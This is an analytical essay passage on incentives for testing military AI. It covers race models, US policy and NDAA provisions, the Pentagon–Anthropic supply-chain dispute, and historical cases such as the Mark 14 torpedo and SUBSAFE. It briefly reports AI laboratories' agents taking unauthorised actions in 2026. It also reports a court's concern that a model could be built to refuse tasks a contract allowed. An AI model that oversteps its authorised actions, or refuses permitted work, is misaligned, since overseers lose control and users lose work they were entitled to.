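The Army's tank-hunting drone can illustrate the choice, using invented numbers in arbitrary units. Six months of testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 20% to 5%. A failure would mean a loss of 200, so testing would reduce the expected loss by 30. Waiting would mean a loss of 24, made up of 18 from six months without the drone, at 3 a month, and 6 from falling behind. Because this is less than 30, an official who bears the whole loss will test.

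| Change to the example | Failure loss avoided, as the official bears it | Cost of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 24 | Test |
| 40% of failures stay secret | 18 | 24 | Field now |
| Half of failures come after the official's posting ends | 15 | 24 | Field now |
| The failure is three years away, and the official discounts the future by 10% a year | 22.5 | 24 | Field now |
| War raises the drone's value to 5 a month | 30 | 36 | Field now |
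| More testers produce the same evidence in three months, which also halves F | 30 | 12 | Test |

Secrecy matters because an official may face no consequences for a failure that nobody hears about. Discounting applies to both sides of the inequality, but it hardly reduces the loss from waiting, which comes within six months. Any one of these three changes is enough to reverse the decision, because this official will field the drone at once if he bears less than 80% of the failure loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competing AI companies, similarly divides the incentive to race into discounting, harm to others and the contest itself.

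In wartime, by contrast, fielding the drone early is the right choice even for someone who counts every victim. Skipping a poor test can also be right. If six months of trials cut the chance of failure only to 10%, they would save 20 lives, but 24 would be lost during the delay.

The last row suggests that more testing capacity would help even if officials were no more conscientious. With enough testers and ranges to finish in three months, even the official who expects to leave before half the failures occur would choose to test, since 15 is more than 12.

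### What models of a race predict

How much a military loses by falling behind depends on what its rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a contest between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

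The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing its own safety level alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting another team win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. Gain and loss balance when

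s = µ / (e × n)

If µ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety. When µ is large, the outcome of the race depends mainly on skill, so teams gain little by skimping on safety.

The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% |
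| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Knowing how close rivals are can increase the danger, because a leader who sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. More competitors usually increase the danger too. With five teams instead of two, the 0% in the middle column rises to 60%.

In this model the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced that certainty with a probability. Two states compete for a military technology, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 20.

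More decisive races are usually more dangerous. As decisiveness (m) approaches zero, both states choose full safety, because cutting corners gives them almost no advantage. Low enmity has a similar effect, where enmity includes how much a state would lose if its rival got the technology first. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect little corner-cutting over a new tank or fighter jet, even between bitter rivals. In one of their simulations, openness about capabilities was safer than secrecy when m was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

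Their example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built intercontinental missiles quickly. By the time it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case fits the model, but it was chosen with hindsight, and nobody has measured m for a real race.

A state that is behind does not always gamble. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, and the danger comes from a laggard that is hostile and close behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI companies, which are more likely to slow down together when safety research advances quickly, the hazard is high and they care more about the future.

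Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of this behaviour with people. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also paid more immediately. Unsafe moves raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers preregistered the hypotheses that a higher maximum risk would make players more cautious and that players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither was supported. Players made unsafe moves about as often at 90% as at 60%, and their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In later exploratory analysis, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe move was the opponent's unsafe move in the previous round. The evidence that falling behind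 drives unsafe moves is weaker, because race position was statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a military accident hurts others.

Most military AI fits these models loosely. An army that gets a better image recogniser three months early has not won anything final, and when the recogniser fails, the harm is usually local. But both sides in a military competition will field systems that can fail, and the basic models count only the winner's system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues included the loser's precautions, both states invested less in safety, because each bore the full cost of its own precautions but received only part of the benefit.

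### The case for speed

In the January strategy, Hegseth told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI system is aligned when it does what people intend. He made the same comparison in his speech that month, describing military AI as a race.

There is a serious argument for fielding systems before testing is finished. Soldiers who die because a useful system was still in testing don't appear in accident reports, so public debate tends to undercount the harm of delay. A gun that shoots down nine attacking drones in ten could save more lives in six months than its errors would take. Use in the field also produces evidence that a test range cannot, because a real enemy adapts. The Department of War wants feedback from operators within days and updates that arrive faster than the enemy can respond. Commercial models improve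 so quickly that a model approved after a year of testing may be worse, and perhaps less safe, than its untested successor. A visible lag could also tempt a rival to attack. Scharre told Rodriguez that the US military might be five or even ten years behind the leading companies in adopting AI, a gap that too much haste does not obviously explain.

The strength of the argument depends on the system. An AI office assistant's errors are often small and easy to reverse, so an organisation can learn from them with little harm. A weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier can kill the passengers. Hegseth's comparison covers both kinds of system, and his memo gives no estimate of either risk.

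He also told officials to judge trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". In the drone example, this means using the wartime value of 5 a month in peacetime, so the drone skips its six months of trials. A supporter could reply that war may come with little warning and that armies need time to learn new tools. That is a good reason to start training early with systems under test, but a weaker reason to skip the tests, because waiting does the least harm in peacetime.

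### Race talk and the level of acceptable risk

A risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody must act. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that governments have not agreed on such thresholds for AI, and that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used arms-race reasoning in their place. By that reasoning, almost any chance of failure can look acceptable if the alternative is defeat by China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of much more powerful future systems rather than fall behind.

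Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute contrast this with the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped found modern risk analysis during a real arms race. He proposed capping the risk from nuclear power at about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level that people accept in ordinary life. He also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and society should decide which to accept.

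The contrast shows that a country can set strict limits while it competes. It proves less about weapons, because Starr's figure was for power stations, and opening a reactor a year late would not have let an enemy win a war. The Pentagon's general safety standard, MIL-STD-882, defines thresholds of acceptable risk for military systems. Khlaaf and Myers West want AI to meet established thresholds like these. A programme could still accept a high risk, but an official would have to record that decision.

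Race talk is also worrying because, in the models, states act on how decisive they believe the race to be. An exaggerated belief can lead them to cut safety for an advantage that does not exist. Hegseth's "speed wins" amounts to a claim that the race is highly decisive. Scharre thinks that in most changes in military tactics, working out how to use a technology mattered more than getting it first, which would mean the race is not very decisive. If he is right, a few months of testing would do little harm to a state's position in the race, provided that troops can experiment with the system in the meantime.

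### Whether there is an arms race

Scharre also rejects the term "arms race". He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more rivals raise their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year and arms races at above 10%. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. AI spending would have had to grow about fifteenfold in a year to raise the whole budget by 10%. In 2025 Scharre still used an estimate of about 1%, and he described the United States and China as competing to adopt AI. Both estimates predate the January 2026 strategy, so the share may have grown since.

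Others object to the term because AI isn't a weapon. Scharre cites the researcher Heather Roff, who argues that the term misrepresents how countries compete, and he compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. This is a fair objection to treating all AI investment as rearmament, but it is weaker for autonomous drones, which are weapons.

Scharre rejects the term "arms race" but still sees a danger in the competition. He describes a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond in kind. A state may rush its tests merely because it believes it is in a race. He therefore advises governments to show rivals that they are investing in testing and to stop calling the competition an arms race, but Hegseth's memo uses the phrase "AI arms race".

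Scharre's own work also suggests that haste can be dangerous even for a military far behind the companies. The Pentagon put the F-35 fighter into production before its first test flight, which the Pentagon's top acquisition official later called "acquisition malpractice". The aircraft still took 25 years to get from initial concept to its first operational deployment.

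## What pushes armed forces to adopt checks early

Five pressures could offset the reasons for haste: a military's own interest in weapons that work, the law, allies, legislators and suppliers. Most of them make officials bear more of the loss from a failure. In the earlier drone example, an official chose to test only if he bore more than 80% of that loss.

### Self-interest

A faulty weapon can kill people on its own side, as American Patriot missiles did when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. An enemy who learns to fool a weapon can make it useless, and commanders stop using equipment they do not trust. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in 2026 that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit. But he said people need confidence that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", AP reported. His caution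 carries some weight because his troops would use such weapons, but it does not commit anyone to testing them.

The January 2026 strategy ties funding to use, so a tool that troops distrust and switch off may lose funding. However, tying funding to use also rewards tools that staff trust too much.

Self-interest works best as a motive for checks against failures that the force itself notices. The recogniser described earlier mislabels about 20 of 10,000 civilian vehicles. At the same error rate, it has a 67% chance of mislabelling none of the 200 friendly vehicles it might see in the same campaign, so the army could finish with no friendly-fire casualties from such errors to investigate.

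A military may not test equipment thoroughly even when a failure would endanger its own troops. The developers of the V-22 Osprey cut its tests short under schedule pressure, although they had strong reason to protect the people aboard.

### Weapons reviews and command responsibility

The weapons review can block a weapon, but how strongly it pushes armed forces to adopt checks early depends on how much time and evidence the lawyers get. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to field counter-drone systems faster. Lawyers should finish reviewing these weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a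 joint task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version on 10 November, so some of these terms may have changed.

The ten-day limit starts only when the lawyers have the information they need, which makes it less drastic than it sounds. Troops under drone attack also have an unusually good case for speed, and the weapons mainly target machines. The memo allows interim approvals only when testing indicates low or manageable risk. Still, under the memo, an official who refuses approval must explain why, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

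Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and failed to prevent or punish them. This gives an officer some reason to ask how a new weapon performed in trials. But the doctrine fits software poorly, because target-recognition software cannot commit a crime and a mistaken strike made in good faith is usually not a war crime. An officer might be liable for knowingly using a weapon that could not tell soldiers from civilians, but a prosecutor would have to prove what the officer knew. An officer who never asks for the test results may therefore be safer from prosecution than one who asks and receives bad ones.

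### Allies who share data and targets

Suppose American software finds a target and passes the coordinates to a British artillery battery. The British officer who orders the battery to fire is accountable for the strike, so she has good reason to ask how often the software is wrong. Britain and most other NATO members are also parties to Additional Protocol I, so they must carry out their own weapons review even if another country has tested the weapon. An American supplier that cannot share its test data could therefore lose a sale.

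An ally's influence depends on what it can withhold. A country that provides bases or radar data, or places a large order, can set conditions, while one that relies on American intelligence may have to accept the coordinates it is given and check them as best it can.

Shared evidence can also lower standards. Under the counter-drone memo, officials must use existing documentation from another service or federal agency to speed up approvals for commanders facing the same threat. This addresses the duplication that Courtney complained about. If allies adopted a similar rule, many countries could rely on a single test, whether or not it was done carefully.

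Congress is considering closer cooperation of this kind with Israel. The House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would each create a technology initiative that includes joint testing and evaluation. Opponents warn that the initiative would shield the partnership from congressional oversight, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. But joint trials could give both countries better data. A case in which an ally refused a system and the Pentagon then tightened its tests would be strong evidence that allies raise standards.

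### What Congress required for fiscal 2026

Congress sets defence policy through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), one of the few bills it passes every year. The act for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many promote faster adoption, but several require the Pentagon to write standards or report on what it is doing.

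Section 1535 required the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. By 31 January 2027 they must send Congress a report that includes a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI. The policy must cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The report must also forecast the technology's development, analyse its effects on military operations and assess how adversaries may use it.

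The committee could make senior officials plan for problems they would otherwise put off. But it has to meet only once every three months, so it may meet just three or four times before the report is due. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and it ends on 31 December 2027. Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence by 30 June that the Pentagon had set it up, though the law does not require a public announcement. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a staff briefing in March.

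Under the five tests, the duty to report counts as binding, but the committee is neither separately funded nor independent, and it has no power to stop a system. The deputy secretary, who helps lead the committee, also grants waivers from the senior review of autonomous weapons.

Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of granting one of those waivers. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long officials expect it to last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Congress has built up this oversight in steps. In the act for fiscal 2024, it required a briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. A year later, it required annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

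These rules should make it harder to grant a waiver quietly, but Congress receives the notice only after the decision, and even an unclassified notice may not be published. The Pentagon also need not send an update if a waiver lasts longer than expected. Basumallik and colleagues, who point out this gap, suggest requiring an update, along with regular reports on waivers that have no end date.

Section 1533 deals more directly with testing. It orders a team led by the chief digital and AI officer to produce a standard method for assessing AI models by 1 June 2027, and requires the Pentagon to assess its major systems by 1 January 2028. Congress set no minimum level of performance. This avoids writing into law a technical standard that could soon be out of date, but it leaves the Pentagon to decide what is good enough. The deadlines also look slow compared with the Pentagon's 30-day target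 for deploying new commercial models.

A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year, and the definition excludes systems used only for research or testing. GenAI.mil easily meets the threshold, but a targeting tool with 60 users would not, even if those users planned every strike in a campaign with it. It is unclear how far the new method will apply to such tools.

Two other provisions could support early checks. Section 1513 requires a security framework that extends to contractors and addresses threats such as poisoned training data and enemy tampering. Officials must weigh the framework's benefits against how much it would slow AI development. Section 1534 promotes isolated computing environments where staff can try AI tools without affecting operational systems. Troops could use these environments to gain experience with a tool while testers are still evaluating it.

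### Where the safeguards for fiscal 2027 stand

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed much more detailed rules for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that would write the existing senior review into law. Autonomous systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. The systems would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting.

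The committee would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. In the earlier drone example, an official who expected 40% of failures to stay secret fielded the drone at once. If the repository cut that share below 20%, he would test the drone first, provided that the failures it recorded counted against him.

The Senate draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It relies on the Pentagon's independent test office, whose proposed budget the administration has cut by two-thirds, and does not specify whether the deputy secretary could still waive the review. The House version is less detailed and would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy. But it would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force, which would make it easier to hold individuals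 accountable.

Neither version was law in early December 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own bill eight days earlier, when a 50–46 vote in favor fell short of the 60 votes needed. Staff then began negotiating a compromise, and party leaders were considering attaching it to a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams.

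If Congress does not pass a final act by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the next Congress has to start again. That might only delay the safeguards. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig expects Jack Reed to chair the Senate committee. Reed co-wrote the bill that supplied much of the committee's language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted that language into the draft. But the new Congress could still drop or weaken the provisions.

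### The Anthropic dispute

A supplier can refuse to sell, or sell only on certain terms. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests how much pressure a supplier can exert through such terms. The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

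Contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down in the winter of 2025–26. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The first limit was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons that pass the required review. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

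On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. They also told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

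Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, one in San Francisco and the other in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | San Francisco district court (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal appeals court in Washington (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the designation | |
| 8 April | | Three judges refuse to suspend the other designation |
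| 27 August | Lin rules that the designation is unlawful | |
| 25 September | | The judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | | The government opposes a rehearing |

In August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She called the record behind the government's actions "slim". In April, the Washington judges had weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. MeriTalk reported that they thought the balance favoured the government.

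The September majority accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions but held that a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter its government model after deployment. The court still thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

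Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

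The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not allow a ban across the whole federal government. Anthropic's pressure therefore failed in its direct aim. But the Pentagon found it hard to do without Claude immediately and used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

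The dispute may have had more influence indirectly. Trump's June memo ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, and restricted unlawful surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's limits concerned the same two subjects. Democratic members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI around the same time. The timing makes some influence plausible, but it does not show that the president or Congress acted because of Anthropic.

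### Private vetoes and OpenAI's alternative

The Pentagon's practical objection is that it cannot depend on a product whose maker may prohibit its use in a lawful mission, perhaps during a war. Emil Michael said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, both much broader than the two limits in the original dispute. He argued that the restrictions also create a problem for the Pentagon's suppliers, because many of them develop weapons.

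Vendor control over military AI also raises a democratic objection, because voters can remove a government that misuses AI but not a company's executives. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, objects to a vendor reserving control over lawful military uses. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, so the disagreement is about whether it can take the business and keep its conditions.

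Anthropic argues that the government punished it for openly setting terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that in its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic warns that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. This argument is stronger against the designation than against the Pentagon's wish to buy elsewhere, because a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can end the contract without barring other companies from using the product in their work for that customer.

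OpenAI published its national security principles on 8 July. It says its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, these limits cover both of Anthropic's subjects and add a third. OpenAI also says that companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone", and supports legislation on the highest-risk uses. Such legislation would answer part of the democratic objection, because elected legislators would set the limits for every supplier.

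The similarity suggests that the Pentagon can work with a company that sets such limits. It is less clear why it treated the companies differently. The wording of the contracts may matter, and so may the question of who decides whether a use breaks the rules. For example, a ban on directing autonomous weapons might still allow a model to rank targets for a person to approve. Lin's finding of retaliation suggests that Anthropic's public criticism of the government was another reason.

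A contract limit is a useful but crude safety measure. It can rule out a dangerous use before anyone has built a test for it, and the supplier may know more about its model's weaknesses than the buyer does. But it produces no evidence that the permitted uses are safe, it does not bind a rival with a similar model, and a supplier can drop the limit to win a contract.

The government's case against Anthropic also supports more testing. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Other suppliers also train and update their language models, which are hard to predict too. If this is a reason to distrust Anthropic, it is also a reason for the Pentagon to test every supplier's updates independently.

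### Unauthorised actions by AI agents

In September 2026 the Pentagon issued an instruction on AI-assisted software that requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. AI laboratories' own agents took unauthorised actions that year, which could have led the Pentagon to tighten its requirements, and this instruction is the closest match in timing. Ordinary concern about faulty code would explain it just as well. MeriTalk describes the instruction as part of a wider effort to modernise military software and mentions no link to the laboratories' incidents.

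## Safety rules adopted after accidents and wartime failures

It is hard to tell whether a recent incident led to a new rule, because the people who know often have reason to keep quiet. Most records of older failures are open, so researchers can check who gave a warning, what the inquiry found and whether anybody gained the power to stop work. Three American cases are especially well documented: a torpedo that often failed in the Second World War, a submarine that sank in peacetime, and the Patriot air-defence system, which failed in different ways in the two wars against Iraq.

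### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the war in December 1941 with the Mark 14 torpedo. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for the torpedo and tested it at the bureau's own station at Newport. Its most advanced part, a secret device called the Mark 6 exploder, released a firing pin when it detected the change in the earth's magnetic field near a steel hull. The pin set off the warhead underneath the ship, where there was no armour. If the torpedo struck the hull instead, the impact was supposed to release the same pin.

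In May 1926 a torpedo with a magnetic exploder sank an old submarine. The Navy ran no other destructive test of the device before the war, according to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the bureau's official history. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* points out that only one of two live shots worked in the 1926 trials, which makes them less impressive than *Torpedoes* suggests.

Torpedoes were expensive, so the Navy wanted them back after practice. Crews replaced the warhead with a water-filled exercise head, which emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedo would float. They also set practice shots to pass beneath the target to avoid damaging it or the torpedo. As a result, nobody tested the exploder, and nobody in the fleet could see how far beneath the target a torpedo had gone.

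The Mark 14 had three main faults:

- It ran about ten feet too deep. Engineers had moved the depth control to a position where it did not respond properly to water pressure. The recorder that Newport used to check the depth was also badly placed and erred in the same way, so the two instruments agreed. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, which gave better evidence, but its staff discounted the nets when they contradicted the recorder.
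- The magnetic exploder could go off as much as 50 feet short of the ship.
- The firing pin often jammed when the torpedo hit a ship squarely, so a perfect shot was more likely to be a dud than a glancing one.

Each fault hid another, so repairing one exposed the next, and to the crews it looked as though nothing had improved. When a torpedo passed far beneath a ship, its magnetic exploder had little chance to go off early. While the magnetic feature was in use, fewer torpedoes depended on a direct hit to set them off.

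The bureau had already been warned. In 1938 a destroyer command practising off California found that half its torpedoes malfunctioned, and many came up with mud on their noses from water 90 feet deep. The bureau's investigator put more weight on signs of poor maintenance. In 1939 a physicist found four causes of early explosions and told the bureau that Newport's engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The bureau ordered corrections but did not make sure they worked.

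Wartime reports from captains met similar resistance. On 24 December 1941 the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and missed with all of them. The bureau first blamed the captains, according to the Navy historian Cox (2017) in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, and the Navy relieved some of them of command. The bureau had some grounds for doubt. With the same equipment, some captains reported hits with more than 60% of their shots and others with less than 10%. A mid-1943 fleet report also listed only nine contact exploder failures in more than 1,800 shots. But the bureau's refusal to believe the captains made their reports less accurate. Cox describes captains who secretly switched off the magnetic exploder, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes.

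The fleet eventually ran its own tests in June 1942, when Admiral Charles Lockwood had the submarine *Skipjack* fire at a net off Australia. A torpedo set for 10 feet cut through the net at 25 feet, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. By then Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat. The bureau acknowledged the depth error on 1 August, and captains could correct for it at once by setting torpedoes shallower.

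The Pacific Fleet ordered its crews to switch off the magnetic exploder on 24 June 1943 according to Cox, or on 24 July according to the bureau's history. On 24 July, the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a large Japanese tanker and then hit it repeatedly without an explosion. The captain kept one torpedo and took it back for inspection. Lockwood's men fired torpedoes into a cliff and dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates, and found that a direct hit jammed the firing pin. The bureau's own tests found the same. A lighter pin and a stronger spring solved the problem in September, 21 months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The historian Clay Blair, quoted in Zimmerman (2013), wrote that submariners in the field had found and fixed every fault despite the bureau's "stubborn opposition". This is slightly unfair to the bureau, which had recommended a stronger spring for the firing pin in 1942.

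This was a forcing event as defined earlier, because realistic testing was already possible before the war. Nets, cliffs and live warheads all existed in the 1930s, and Japan had tested its torpedoes extensively against real ships. Admiral William Blandy, the bureau's chief, told Newport in 1943 that even with peacetime budgets, much of the work "could and should have been accomplished years ago". He made it permanent policy that the Navy would adopt no torpedo device until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle. The policy could keep a bad torpedo out of service if followed, but Blandy sent the order to the station whose tests had failed and named no outside office to enforce it.

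### The loss of the *Thresher*

The *Thresher*, commissioned in 1961, was the first of a new class of nuclear submarines that could dive much deeper than earlier ones. About 3,000 of its pipe joints were silver-brazed, meaning shipyard workers had joined the metal with silver solder instead of welding it. At depth, many of these joints had to withstand the full pressure of the sea.

The Navy knew such joints could fail. In November 1960 one gave way on the submarine *Barbel*, which nearly sank, although nobody died. In August 1962 the Bureau of Ships in Washington asked the shipyard overhauling the *Thresher* to test her joints with ultrasound, then a new technique. The yard wanted to test only the joints it had repaired, and the two sides agreed to add older ones that workers could reach easily in the time available, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*. The yard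 tested 145 of these and rejected 14%, or about 20. If the rest were no better, the ship had more than 400 substandard joints. But easily reached joints are not a random sample, so the true number could have been higher or lower.

Weekly reports of the test results on the old joints went to the yard's senior officers, including its admiral, according to testimony that the U.S. Navy has released. The yard did not extend the tests, because that would have meant stripping insulation from pipes, delaying the ship and raising the cost. The Bureau of Ships received the yard's report only after the *Thresher* had sunk.

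Senior officers also thought the submarine's joints were sound because they had survived more than 40 dives to test depth, a series of explosive shock tests and a pressure test in the yard. This was weak evidence. Under the formula for clean trials, 40 dives without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about one dive in 14. The shock tests could also have weakened joints that had been sound on earlier dives.

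On 10 April 1963 the US Navy submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry thought that a joint had probably burst in the engine room and that salt water had short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks, but moisture froze in the air pipes and blocked them, and the submarine was too heavy to rise. Before the accident, crews had tested this system only for a few seconds at a time in shallow water. A longer test on a sister ship at the pier also produced ice in the pipes.

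The court could not establish the cause conclusively, according to the U.S. Navy's *Department of Navy Releases Records Related to Loss of USS Thresher* (2020). A volunteer team that studied the court's papers for the U.S. Naval Institute gives the electrical supply a larger role. In its view, the reactor's coolant pumps were running at high speed, which required a lot of power, and their loss of power shut down the reactor. A smaller leak would then have been enough to sink the ship.

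### How SUBSAFE works

After the sinking, the Navy limited how deep all its submarines could go, and within two months it created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. It issued the certification rules on 20 December 1963. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who was in charge of the programme's technical requirements, explained the rules to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003).

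SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine or bring it back to the surface. The Navy writes the requirements into contracts for building and overhauling submarines. Everyone who works on a covered part signs a record of the material, the weld or the test. Without that record, the part does not count towards certification, even if the work was good. Reviewers outside the work crew check the records, and auditors inspect a sample of the installed equipment.

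The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, then presents the evidence to a certifying official. An engineer from the Navy's technical authority and a representative of the submarine safety office must both attend and agree. Any of the three can stop the process until somebody resolves the problem. Approval allows only sea trials, and the ship needs another review before unrestricted service. The certifying official for a new submarine heads the organisation that buys submarines, so the independence of the decision depends largely on the engineer and the safety office.

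Certification continues after delivery. Anyone who opens a covered system for repair must document the work, test it and restore the system to its certified state. Crews and shipyards inspect critical parts at fixed intervals. Auditors visit the shipyards, the fleet and headquarters. Specialist engineers, not the programme manager, grant waivers and are accountable for the risk. By the five tests set out earlier, this certification is the closest real equivalent to the hypothetical certificate.

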